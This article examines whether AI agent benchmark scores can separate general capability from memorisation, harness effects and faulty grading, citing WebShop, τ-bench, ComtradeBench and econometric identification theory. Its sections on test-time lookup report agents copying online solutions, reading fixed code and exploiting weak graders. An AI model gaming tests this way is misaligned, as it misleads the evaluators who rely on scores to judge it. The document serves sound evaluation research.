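# Benchmark identifiability: telling general capability from memorisation in agent scores

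## What does an agent benchmark measure?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it finishes a task or runs out of turns. An agent benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, each with an automatic check at the end. Researchers run an agent on the collection and report its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Most people who look at that number want to know how the agent would do in a shop, phone or code repository other than the one in the test. Benchmark identifiability is the question of whether they can infer this from the success rate. An agent may complete a task because it understands its tools, because it repeats a pattern from training, or because it has seen the answer before, and the success rate counts all three the same way.

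*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a small and fairly old benchmark, shows the parts most clearly. It simulates an online shop with about 1.18 million products scraped from amazon.com, and crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions for it. The shop is the environment, the real or simulated system in which the agent acts. It has a search page, a list of results, a page for each item, and further pages of item details. Its search engine always returns the same results for the same query.

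### One shopping task from start to finish

In the WebShop task of *AgentBench* (2023), a suite of agent tests, the model first receives a short set of rules, then one complete example of buying a bottle of perfume, and then the real task. Each round, it sees a stripped-down text version of the current web page and a list of available actions. It writes a brief thought and then an action, which can be search[keywords] if the page has a search bar, or click[value], where the value must be one of the listed buttons. An action that breaks the rules has no effect.

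The interface consists of the action names, the format of their arguments and the page layout. It is a convention, separate from the shop itself. For example, Yao and colleagues call the second action choose[...] in their paper, while it is click[...] in AgentBench, but the button does the same thing in both.

*ReAct* (2022), a paper on models that write out their reasoning between actions, reproduces two attempts to follow the same instruction, which is to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Both attempts start with the same search and get the same results. In one, the model clicks the top result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps at $85, and buys it. In the other, the model writes that the top result is the wrong flavour and that the third is at least banana crisps. It then opens the third result, selects the apple cinnamon flavour and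 the pack of sixteen, and buys it.

A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with observations and actions in order. In its engineering guidance on agent evaluations, Anthropic also calls this a transcript or trace. It calls each attempt a trial and recommends running several per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

Buying ends the episode, and then comes the check. Each product in WebShop carries hidden attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" that the agent never sees as a list. A program compares the purchase with what the instruction asked for:

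reward = type factor × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The type factor lowers the reward for a purchase that is plainly the wrong kind of thing, such as butter for a customer who wanted plant-based meat, even if both are cruelty-free and come in packs of two. The careful banana-chip attempt earned 1.0 and the hasty one 0.125. (One breakdown that gives 0.125 is a single condition met out of four, halved for the type.)

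Yao and colleagues report two averages of this reward. The task score is the mean reward times 100, and the success rate is the percentage of attempts that earned the full reward of 1. The two can differ widely. Their agent with the best task score averaged 62.4 points but completed only 28.7% of the tasks, while human experts averaged 82.1 points and completed 59.6%.

The check covers only the purchase. Any item that meets the conditions gets full marks, even if the agent picked it by luck or habit, or the crowdworker had a different item in mind.

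Another layer of software, the harness, connects the model to the shop. It assembles the prompt, keeps the memory and turns the model's text into an action. *HiPER* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses a different WebShop harness from AgentBench's. HiPER's prompt contains a step count, the last few observations and actions, and a list of currently admissible actions, from which the model has to pick one and place it between tags. Such details can change a score. For the household simulator ALFWorld, AgentBench's harness replaces a malformed action with the valid action that most resembles it, so a model can still act despite small formatting errors. In AgentBench's WebShop prompt, an invalid action loses the model a turn. Across all of AgentBench, 13.6% of the open models' attempts ended in the category "Invalid Action", against 4.6% for commercial models.

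Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, treat a score as the joint product of model, harness, environment, evaluator and computing budget. Even a tool's schema, which declares the tool to the model, may have to change between providers. OpenAI's strict mode requires every argument to be marked as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the usual schema language. Zhu and colleagues argue that if two models score 62 and 58 under a shared harness, the difference supports a comparison of the models under that harness. Finding out whether the ranking would hold under other conditions requires a separate test of robustness.

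### How training and testing come to share a shop

Language models learn to act in such environments in two main ways. One is imitation. In trajectory fine-tuning, a strong model plays the teacher, and a weaker one learns to reproduce the teacher's successful trajectories. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentTuning*, ran GPT-4 on 1,485 instructions from WebShop's training portion and kept only the 351 attempts that earned full reward. With trajectories from five other environments this came to 1,866, on which they trained the open model Llama 2, mixing in ordinary chat data at a ratio of four to one. The training maximises

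0.2 × average of log π(y | x) over agent data + 0.8 × average of log π(y | x) over chat data

where x is the instruction and the history so far, y is the recorded response, and π(y | x) is the probability that the student gives to it. Nothing in this objective separates a decision from the word for it. If the teacher wrote click[Buy Now], the student improves by making "click" more probable at that point, whether or not anything in the student corresponds to what clicking does.

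Zeng and colleagues tested the trained models on 200 WebShop instructions, which they correctly labelled "held-in", and separately on six environments not used in the agent training. On those six, their largest model was comparable to GPT-3.5. They also found that training had sharply reduced formatting errors, repeated outputs and refusals, and concluded that the model already had the ability before agent training. The results on the six unfamiliar environments are better evidence for this than the drop in formatting errors, which seems weak support because it would also be expected if much of the gain were fluency in a particular format.

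The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. The model attempts a task, the check returns a reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. Yao and colleagues did this in WebShop in 2022, starting from an agent that had imitated human shoppers. The average attempt shrank from 9.4 steps to 4.8. The task score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, but the agent got worse at choosing options such as size and colour, and its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent had become quicker to buy products that were roughly right, and this reward formula gives credit for such purchases.

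Training of this kind is now a large business. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe reinforcement learning environments as central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

An environment with an automatic check takes a lot of work to build, and the program that grades a test can also supply the reward for training, so the same environment tends to be used for both. WebShop was built for both uses. Yao and colleagues randomly divided its instructions into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for the test. The test instructions are new to the agent, but the shop, products, page layout and action names are the same as in training. A random split like this guards against an agent that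 has only memorised particular instructions, but any habit that works throughout the shop will also work on the test. Yao and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested that later work could split by product category instead.

Agents are still commonly trained and evaluated in the same environments. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (August 2026), a reinforcement learning paper, trains and evaluates its agents in the same two environments, ALFWorld and WebShop.

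### The score and the claim

A WebShop success rate directly measures the average outcome on a few hundred instructions, in one simulated shop, through one interface and one harness. People want to draw a much wider conclusion from it, that the model has an environment-invariant capability. This is an ability that persists when the interface or the surroundings change but the task stays the same.

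Yao and colleagues tested part of the wider claim. They ran their agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites without further training and graded 100 purchases on each by hand. The agent trained only by imitation succeeded 27% of the time on Amazon and 21% on eBay, compared with 29% on the original benchmark. This is evidence of transfer, because the products and the search engine had both changed, but it is limited. A simple rule that searches for the instruction text and buys the first result succeeded 19% of the time on Amazon, so the agent's lead there was eight points on 100 purchases. A converter also turned the live pages into the simple text format used in training, so the interface stayed the same.

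A change of interface could reveal a difference between two agents that are tied on a leaderboard. For example, two agents might each complete 60% of WebShop's test tasks, and even succeed on the same ones. The first reads the tool descriptions in its prompt, finds that click[value] selects a button, and uses the action for that purpose. The second has had long training in this shop and produces "click" because the training trajectories had "click" at that point. Deleting the tool descriptions from its prompt would not change its output.

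Suppose the shop's click[value] action is renamed press[value]. The prompt gives the new name with the old description, and the products, buttons and final check stay the same. The reading agent writes "press" and still succeeds 60% of the time. The repeating agent writes "click", which the shop no longer accepts. Its success rate falls to zero because every purchase ends with the renamed action on the Buy Now button.

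The second agent is a caricature, but a real agent has behaved much like it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) made this change in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* and reproduce a fine-tuned agent's attempt to buy a men's dress shirt. The agent tried to click an option, and the environment returned an error message that gave "press" as the word to use instead. The agent then tried to click a size.

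Most real agents presumably fall between the two. One might write "click" out of habit, read the error, switch to "press" and lose only a turn. Handling the new name also doesn't show that an agent is invariant to other changes. The reading agent might still fail in a shop that hides its prices until checkout.

The current wording of the problem comes from the same paper, which appeared in February 2026. Gu and colleagues distinguish semantic learning, where an agent picks tools by what they do, from an interface shortcut, where its success depends on names and formats it saw in training. They write that benchmark scores alone "are not identifiable evidence of environment-invariant capability", because either can produce the same success rate on the original interface. "Identifiable" is a statistical term meaning roughly that enough data of the given kind would settle the matter. Any particular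 high-scoring agent may still have the capability, but its score alone does not establish this.

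## What else besides general capability can raise a score?

The fine-tuned agent that kept writing "click" had learned which words the shop accepts, and it stopped succeeding when one action was renamed. At least six other mechanisms can raise a score without making an agent more useful elsewhere. Renaming an action would not remove the gains from most of them, but for each one, some other change to the benchmark would.

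### What a model remembers from training

A model can also score well because it has seen the task before. When benchmark tasks or their solutions are in its training data, which researchers call contamination, it can reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case from the AutoLab benchmark. The task involved sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a network of 60 comparisons that was already public, and the grader gave it the full reward of 1.0. The record of the attempt contains no independent search for a network, so the model presumably knew this one from training. The agent would not succeed on a variant with no published solution. Its result would be useful to an engineer who needed a sorting network,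 but it is very weak evidence that the agent can discover new ones.

Shao and colleagues measure this kind of inflation with a simple difference:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score with the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 across the paired comparisons. Each comparison was built around a known shortcut, so this range doesn't show how inflated a typical benchmark score is. Often G can't be computed because nobody has run the task without the shortcut.

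An agent can also know the particular website, application or repository without ever having seen the task. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, report a case that shows what such familiarity can be worth, although there the model lacked it. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent downloads trade records page by page from a simulated data service and cleans them. On a task about duplicate records, GPT-4o began all 30 attempts by asking for page 0, but the service numbers its pages from 1 and rejected the request. In 14 attempts the model eventually tried page 1 and went on to solve the task. In the other 16 it repeated the same request between four and nine times and then submitted no records. (The error message carried a flag that marked the request as worth retrying, which can't have helped.)

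Every attempt that obtained any records removed the duplicates perfectly. A model that had trained on this service would have known the page numbering, and might have scored twice as high without being any better at cleaning data. The advantage would disappear in an equivalent service with different conventions. Coding agents can have a similar advantage in famous repositories, whose file names and functions appear widely on the public internet.

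Developers can also train a model on the benchmark's type of task without touching the test items. One popular target is τ-bench, a June 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra in which the agent plays a customer-service representative. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to look things up and change a database. *Rollout-Time Intervention*, a 2026 paper on agent training, names a separate training dataset, AReaL, for its results on the second version, τ²-bench. The documentation of Sierra's *τ-Bench* now describes an interface for reinforcement learning, with separate training and test splits. For evaluation alone, the documentation says to use the "base" split, which contains every task, so a model trained on the training split would presumably be tested on tasks it had trained on.

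This kind of practice can teach real skills, such as checking the policy before issuing a refund, but it would be a mistake to read the higher score as a gain in general ability. An evaluator could remove the advantage by using a type of task the model's developers did not practise on, or by giving all the models under comparison the same practice.

### Finding the answer during the test

Interface shortcuts, recall and familiarity with an environment all depend on memory of training material, and practice on a type of task partly does. An agent can also succeed without any such memory, for example by looking up the solution during the test.

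In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cases where agents had looked up the solution. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, three of GPT-5's successes and one of o3's came from online write-ups of the original competitions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix past bugs in open-source software, o3 twice read a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. These are few cases among 40 and 498 tasks, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed some.

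Looking up a solution is a separate problem from training-data contamination, because it can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model. Writing new tasks doesn't prevent lookup once the solutions are online. Blocking internet access prevents it unless the answer is already in the environment. CAISI found that its agents had discovered a Cybench solution string that was accidentally included in a configuration file.

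### An agent that says nothing

Some of τ-bench's airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with its expected state. The database should be unchanged after a correct refusal, but it is also unchanged if the agent never replies.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns only empty responses gets credit for 19 of the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench, or 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard from Princeton, 13 of the 26 entries score below 38%.

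The effect is much smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues classify 6% of them as intentionally unsolvable, and Zhang and colleagues found that a do-nothing trajectory satisfied 5 of 115.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues use two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means a positive result from the grader indicates success. The silent agent violates task validity because it passes without knowing anything about airline tickets. It would fail if the grader also required it to look up the ticket and tell the customer why the change is impossible.

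Sierra has only partly fixed the benchmark. In March 2026 it released τ³-bench, with more than 75 task corrections. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, these remove incorrect expected actions and ambiguities and tighten the evaluation criteria. But *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (November 2026) compares the releases' scoring rules and reports that airline tasks still use the same two checks, one on the database and one on any required output. A silent agent would therefore probably still pass a refusal task that requires no particular output. In retail, the new release adds statements about the conversation for a language model to judge, but only 40 of the 112 tasks that use this type of scoring include such statements.

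The original airline tasks had other faults. Princeton's benchmark page lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems in their grading or specification, and the group now offers a cleaned set of 26. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that required the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it.

A language model that judges the whole conversation would catch an empty reply, but it can miss changes that the policy forbids. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations in τ²-bench and found that such a judge agreed with the benchmark's own grading only 56.2% of the time. Human reviewers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11 conversations. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. In one conversation, the agent wrongly cancelled a reservation and the exchange ended politely. The database check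 easily catches this error, so it seems better to add a conversation check than to replace the database check.

Shao and colleagues point out that a faulty grader can inflate a score even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. Agents do sometimes exploit graders deliberately, but CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks.

### When the harness does the work

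ComtradeBench is meant to test whether an agent can cope with an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates, drop rows that contain only totals, and submit what remains. In the published version, the harness did all of this, and the model filled in a few slots in a template, such as which query to run. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8.

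Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as S(m, c, j), the reward that model m receives when it runs in scaffold c (their word for the harness) and scorer j grades the result. A leaderboard changes m and keeps the other two at fixed values, c₀ and j₀. People then read the differences as differences between models. The paper gives a condition under which this fails completely. Suppose that

1. the harness makes every decision that matters for carrying out the task, so that nothing in the score depends on the model beyond the slots in the template, and
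2. the scorer looks only at the form of the submission and at what the submission reports about itself.

Then for any two models that fill in the template equivalently,

S(m₁, c₀, j₀) = S(m₂, c₀, j₀)

and no calculation on the leaderboard can recover anything about the models. In the terms of the previous section, the models' ability is not identifiable from these scores, however many of them there are.

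ComtradeBench met both conditions. Its scorer compared the number of submitted records with the number declared in the submission, but never checked the records against the true ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set. An empty file with tidy documentation scored 0.648.

To separate the two problems, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the duplicates task in two harnesses, the original one and a slim one that leaves every decision to the model. They graded each attempt twice, once with the original scorer and once against the true records. The second grade is an F1 score, which is 1 if the submission contains all of the true records and nothing else, and 0 if it contains none of them. Each figure is an average over five random seeds.

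| Model | Original scorer, original harness | Original scorer, slim harness | True records, original harness | True records, slim harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 | 0.781 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
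| GPT-4o mini | 0.987 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

In the original harness, all seven models submitted identical files, so they tie under either scorer. This suggests that the harness can produce a tie without the bad scorer. The bad scorer distorts the scores once the models make their own decisions. GPT-5 then submitted exactly the right records and received 0.768, while Llama submitted no correct records and still received 0.523.

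The paper also states a converse. If the model makes every important decision and the scorer rewards correct work, then any difference between two models on the same seeds reflects a difference in their behaviour. From this comes a rule for checking a benchmark:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

The model, not the harness, must make the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure. If the harness makes them, the benchmark's developers can let the model make them instead, or describe the score as that of the whole system.

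Handing decisions back to the model can distort scores in a new way. In a larger run of the slim harness, with five tasks and ten seeds, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Those zeros are little evidence of whether the two can handle failed requests, because the slim harness also makes the model write out every cleaned record again in its final call. Llama sent an empty list in that call, but it had collected about 83% of the records in an intermediate version where the harness wrote the file. Zhang and colleagues dropped a further task because its 750 records exceeded their output limit.

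ComtradeBench is an extreme case. The researchers who built it classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks, and it was the only one that graded purely on form. Harness effects seem to be more widespread. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 15 retail tasks in each of τ-bench's four harnesses. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another, and the ranking of the models changed between harnesses. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks, and repeating one combination of model and harness with identical settings moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867.

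The Princeton leaderboard has a larger gap on the 50 airline tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 56% in τ-bench's own tool-calling harness but 18% in the general-purpose harness of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50% in the tool-calling harness and 54% in the general-purpose one, so o4-mini's six-point lead became a 36-point deficit. These are single runs, but o4-mini's 38-point drop is 19 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. At 18%, it must also have failed at least ten of the tasks that the silent agent passes. If a model's lead comes from its harness, the lead should shrink or disappear when both models are run in several harnesses.

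A harness can supply the answers. In December 2025 the Princeton group removed all results from one of τ-bench's harnesses because the harness's file of worked examples included some from the test set. A model could copy from these without having memorised anything in training.

Several mechanisms can raise the score in a single run. For example, a model trained extensively on customer-service dialogues might be tested in a customer-service harness. It might follow a test example in its prompt on one task, then do nothing on another and get credit for a refusal. The success rate would count both tasks as completed.

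### Failures that are not the agent's fault

Faults in grading and task design can also lower a score. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The recorded verdict was wrong in 23 cases, or 15.3%. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible; one, for example, needed the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery. The error rate ranged from none of 24 attempts in WorkArena to five of 23 in WebArena. The sample contained only recorded failures, so it can't be used to estimate how many recorded successes were wrong.

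*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a correct run in τ²-bench that was graded as a failure. A customer cancels two reservations and asks for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent makes the right changes and correctly answers $708, from flights at $402 and $306. The expected answer in the benchmark is $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations.

A sound test can become inaccurate when something it depends on changes. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, used live websites for some of its browser tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, making one agent's score on that section 28 percentage points too low.

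Fixing faulty benchmark tasks can move scores in either direction. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, corrected some of its tasks. Averaged over all the agents, the pass rate on one task rose from 5.0% to 69.2%. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because a broken set-up had left the old grader with no correct answer to compare against, and it had been passing wrong answers.

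## Why can a score not reveal which mechanism produced it?

The log of an attempt sometimes shows how an agent succeeded, and CAISI found its cases of cheating by searching logs. A success rate leaves out that detail. Even a full log may not show whether an agent remembered the right click or worked it out, because both can produce the same log entry. Economists had the same problem more than a century ago when they tried to work out supply and demand from market prices, and they developed exact terms for it.

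### The identification problem

Suppose an economist knows the price of pig iron and the quantity sold in each of the last thirty years, and wants to find the demand curve. This curve shows how much buyers would take at each price, an amount that falls as the price rises. The supply curve shows how much producers would offer, which rises with the price. The market settles where the two curves cross, so each year's data give only one crossing point.

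In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, Lewbel (2018) credits Philip Wright with apparently being the first to recognise the problem, in 1915. Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was actually the supply curve. Demand had shifted from year to year, so the points where it crossed supply traced out the supply curve. More data of this kind would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but would not have shown the slope of the demand curve.

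In Lewbel's definition, θ is the quantity of interest and φ is everything that could be learned from unlimited data of the available kind. θ is identified if φ and the model's assumptions determine it uniquely. If two values of θ would produce the same φ, they are observationally equivalent, and no amount of that data can distinguish them.

Economists call a quantity set identified when the data confine it to a range but don't determine its exact value. Suppose 80% of recipients reply to a survey, and 60% of those who reply say they support a policy. Then 48% of all recipients are known supporters, and the 20% who didn't reply could all be opponents or all be supporters. The true share of supporters is therefore between 48% and 68%. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow that range.

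Collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise but does not solve this problem. An estimate of a coin's bias is rough after 100 tosses and much better after 10,000. Lewbel puts identification logically before estimation because, if θ is not identified, no method of estimation can be relied on to approach its true value as the data grow. The error bars on a leaderboard only measure noise. If a score is 70% plus or minus one point, the margin describes how far the score might move on another sample of similar tasks, and it would be the same if every success came from memory.

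### One score from two mechanisms

A small model makes the problem concrete. Suppose an agent solves a task by capability with probability c. When that fails, it solves the task from memory with probability m. Its expected success rate is

S = c + (1 − c)m

Now suppose that S is 0.70. Here are three agents that fit, with the number of successes to expect on 100 tasks:

| c | m | Solved by capability | Solved from memory | S |
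|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 70 | 0.70 |

Infinitely many other pairs of c and m give the same score. For any c from 0 to 0.70, the matching value is m = (0.70 − c)/(1 − c). If c were above 0.70, m would have to be negative.

More tasks of the same kind don't help. If the tasks are independent, the probability of completing exactly k out of n is proportional to

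Sᵏ(1 − S)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

and c and m enter it only through S. The three agents in the table therefore have the same chance of every possible result, on a benchmark of any size. On 100 tasks, a score of 0.70 has a 95% margin of about nine points, so c could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. On 10,000 tasks the margin is about 0.9 points, and c could be anywhere from 0 to 0.709. With unlimited tasks the range is 0 to 0.70, and no further data of this kind can shrink it. In the economists' terms, S is identified and c is only set identified.

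In this model, c can be no higher than the score, so a low score limits capability more tightly than a high one. An agent that scores 0.05, for example, has a c of at most 0.05. Scores are less reliable for ranking agents, because memorisation can put a less capable agent ahead of a more capable one. An agent with c = 0.25 and m = 0.60 scores 0.70, while an agent with c = 0.50 and no memory of the tasks scores 0.50.

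Even the upper limit depends on an assumption, which is that an agent never fails a task it is able to do. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference about capability, and that evaluators should state the theory behind it. One of the theories they borrow from educational testing has a "guess" probability g, for success without the required skills, and a "slip" probability s, for failure despite having them. If a is the share of tasks for which the agent has the skills, and g and s are the same for every task, then

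S = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)g

When s = 0, this is the two-mechanism model with g in place of memory. But if slips are possible, an agent with the skills for every task and a slip rate of 0.30 also scores 0.70, so a could be anything from 0 to 1. The faulty graders in the last section would have the same effect as slips, since they record successes as failures.

Jo and Wilson also show how much estimates of a model's skills can depend on assumptions. They tested seven open models on eight language tasks and estimated the models' skills from the same answers in several ways. In one statistical model, only weak social reasoning could explain poor results on movie recommendations. Another also included world knowledge as a skill, which could explain part of those results, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

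Some researchers avoid the problem by not trying to separate the mechanisms. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model writes questions and criticises another's answers. If an answer survives the criticism, the question may have been easy, or the critic may have missed a real error. The outcome is the same in both cases, so the data can't separate skill at writing questions from skill at criticism. The paper therefore merges the two into a single ability. The equivalent for an agent benchmark would be to report S and make no claim about c. That is a good measurement, but it doesn't tell most leaderboard readers what they want to know.

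### What can narrow the range

In Wright's case, the supply curve became visible because demand moved while supply did not. An evaluator likewise needs a change that affects memory but not capability. Suppose the agent that scored 0.70 takes a second test of equally difficult tasks, on which memory cannot help. Its expected score there is c. If it averages 0.40 over enough of these tasks, then c is about 0.40, and m on the original test was about 0.50.

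That example depends heavily on its assumptions. The drop in score will look like memorisation if the new tasks are harder than the old ones, and memorisation will look like capability if the agent has also practised on the new tasks. The change must also affect the mechanism being tested for. Gu and colleagues measure how much an agent's score differs between the original interface and a renamed one. This can expose an interface shortcut, but an agent that remembers which product to buy might find it just as easily with "press" as with "click".

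*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) uses the term "context blindness" for benchmarks that never vary the context, so that success doesn't show whether a system is generally competent or optimised for that one task. It proposes that designers ask, before building a benchmark, whether a system without the claimed capability could pass it. Such a system could pass WebShop with its original interface.

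Outside knowledge of the training data can also narrow the range. Suppose a developer can show that at most 10% of the benchmark's tasks were in the training data. Then recall can explain at most 10 of the 70 successes in every 100 tasks. Capability must explain at least 60, so c lies between 0.60 and 0.70. If none of the tasks could have been in the data, because they were written after training ended and kept private, then c is 0.70. Such evidence limits only recall of the tasks themselves. If the agent had practised in the same shop on other instructions, much of its score could still come from that practice, and the evaluator would need a separate bound for it.

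### When a high score is still evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude that a high score is worthless without a second test. Identification concerns what the data could establish by themselves, and people usually know something else about the agent. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine the two:

P(capable | high score) = P(high score | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(high score)

Suppose that before the test an agent is as likely as not to be capable, and that a capable agent gets a high score with probability 0.8. An agent that isn't capable can only get a high score if it has memorised enough of the benchmark. Let q be the probability of that, and suppose it then also gets a high score with probability 0.8. The rule gives

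P(capable | high score) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × q × 0.8) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

If q is 0.05, as it might be for a new and private benchmark, the high score raises the probability that the agent is capable from 50% to about 95%. If q is 0.5, the probability rises to 67%. If every incapable agent would have memorised the benchmark, q is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

So a high score can be strong evidence, but how strong depends on what is known about memorisation. The same result on a million similar tasks would leave the probability at 1/(1 + q) if q stayed the same, though a larger benchmark might be harder to memorise, which would make q smaller. For a public environment like WebShop, which developers have used for training since 2022, q could be large, and it seems hard for anyone outside a laboratory to estimate it well.

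### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of the memorising agent, a machine that would pass the Turing Test using only a list. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine repeats the search using all three sentences, and it continues this way for the hour. Every reply is sensible, whatever the judge types, but Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and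 any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

Block also imagines a chess player, Jones, who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly without needing to know anything about chess. The agents that CAISI caught copying from online write-ups did something similar.

Block says his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, however long its list, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so the number of possible conversations would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

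That reply works against a definition but is little use to an evaluator, who has to deal with machines that can exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, passing the test is statistical proof that a machine is not relying on such a list.

Shieber (2014) calculates how long the list could last in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so the number of things a judge might have said doubles about 17 times a second. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit vastly smaller than an atom), would run out after about 37 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if signals have to cross the memory in time for a reply. A memory with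 a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

This answer is convincing for open conversation, where the judge can say anything, but much weaker for a benchmark, where the designers have already chosen the questions. WebShop's test has only 500 instructions, and its search results never vary, so an agent that repeats a recorded sequence of actions should reach the same product. The table therefore needs only one sequence per instruction, with no branches for unexpected results. At ten actions per sequence, that is 5,000 actions, which would fit in a small text file. A script that replays recorded actions without looking at the screen is a working example of such a table.

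In τ-bench, a simulated customer can word the same request in different ways, so a lookup table would have to be much larger to produce a sensible conversation. But the grader mostly checks the final state of the database, so a memorised list of the correct changes might be enough to pass many tasks.

Shieber's calculation can also count in an agent's favour. A stored list can explain less of an agent's success when the test can vary more freely and its designers choose the tasks later. Success on thousands of long, varied and newly written tasks would be very hard to attribute to verbatim storage.

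Benchmark evaluators also have an easier problem than Block's because they can expose a lookup table by changing the questions. Block's machine has a sensible reply for every possible input, so no change to the questions within the hour would expose it. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes this and locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour. An evaluator doesn't need to take a side, because a table of 500 shopping trips fails on the 501st instruction, and that failure is visible without looking inside the agent.

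### Buying skill with data

Memory could still explain the scores of most real agents, even though they handle instructions they have never seen and so are clearly not lists of recorded answers. Chollet (2019) gives the reason in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that developers can use unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data to produce any level of skill at a fixed task, and that this skill then masks how well the system generalises.

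For example, a program could play a video game using a table of situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action recorded there. The program generalises a little, because it can act in situations it has never encountered. How far it generalises depends on its measure of similarity, which stays the same however much data it stores. But developers can generate as many situations from the game as they like. With enough of them, every new situation will be close to a stored one, and the program can reach any level of skill. Each addition raises its score without improving its ability to cope with a different game.

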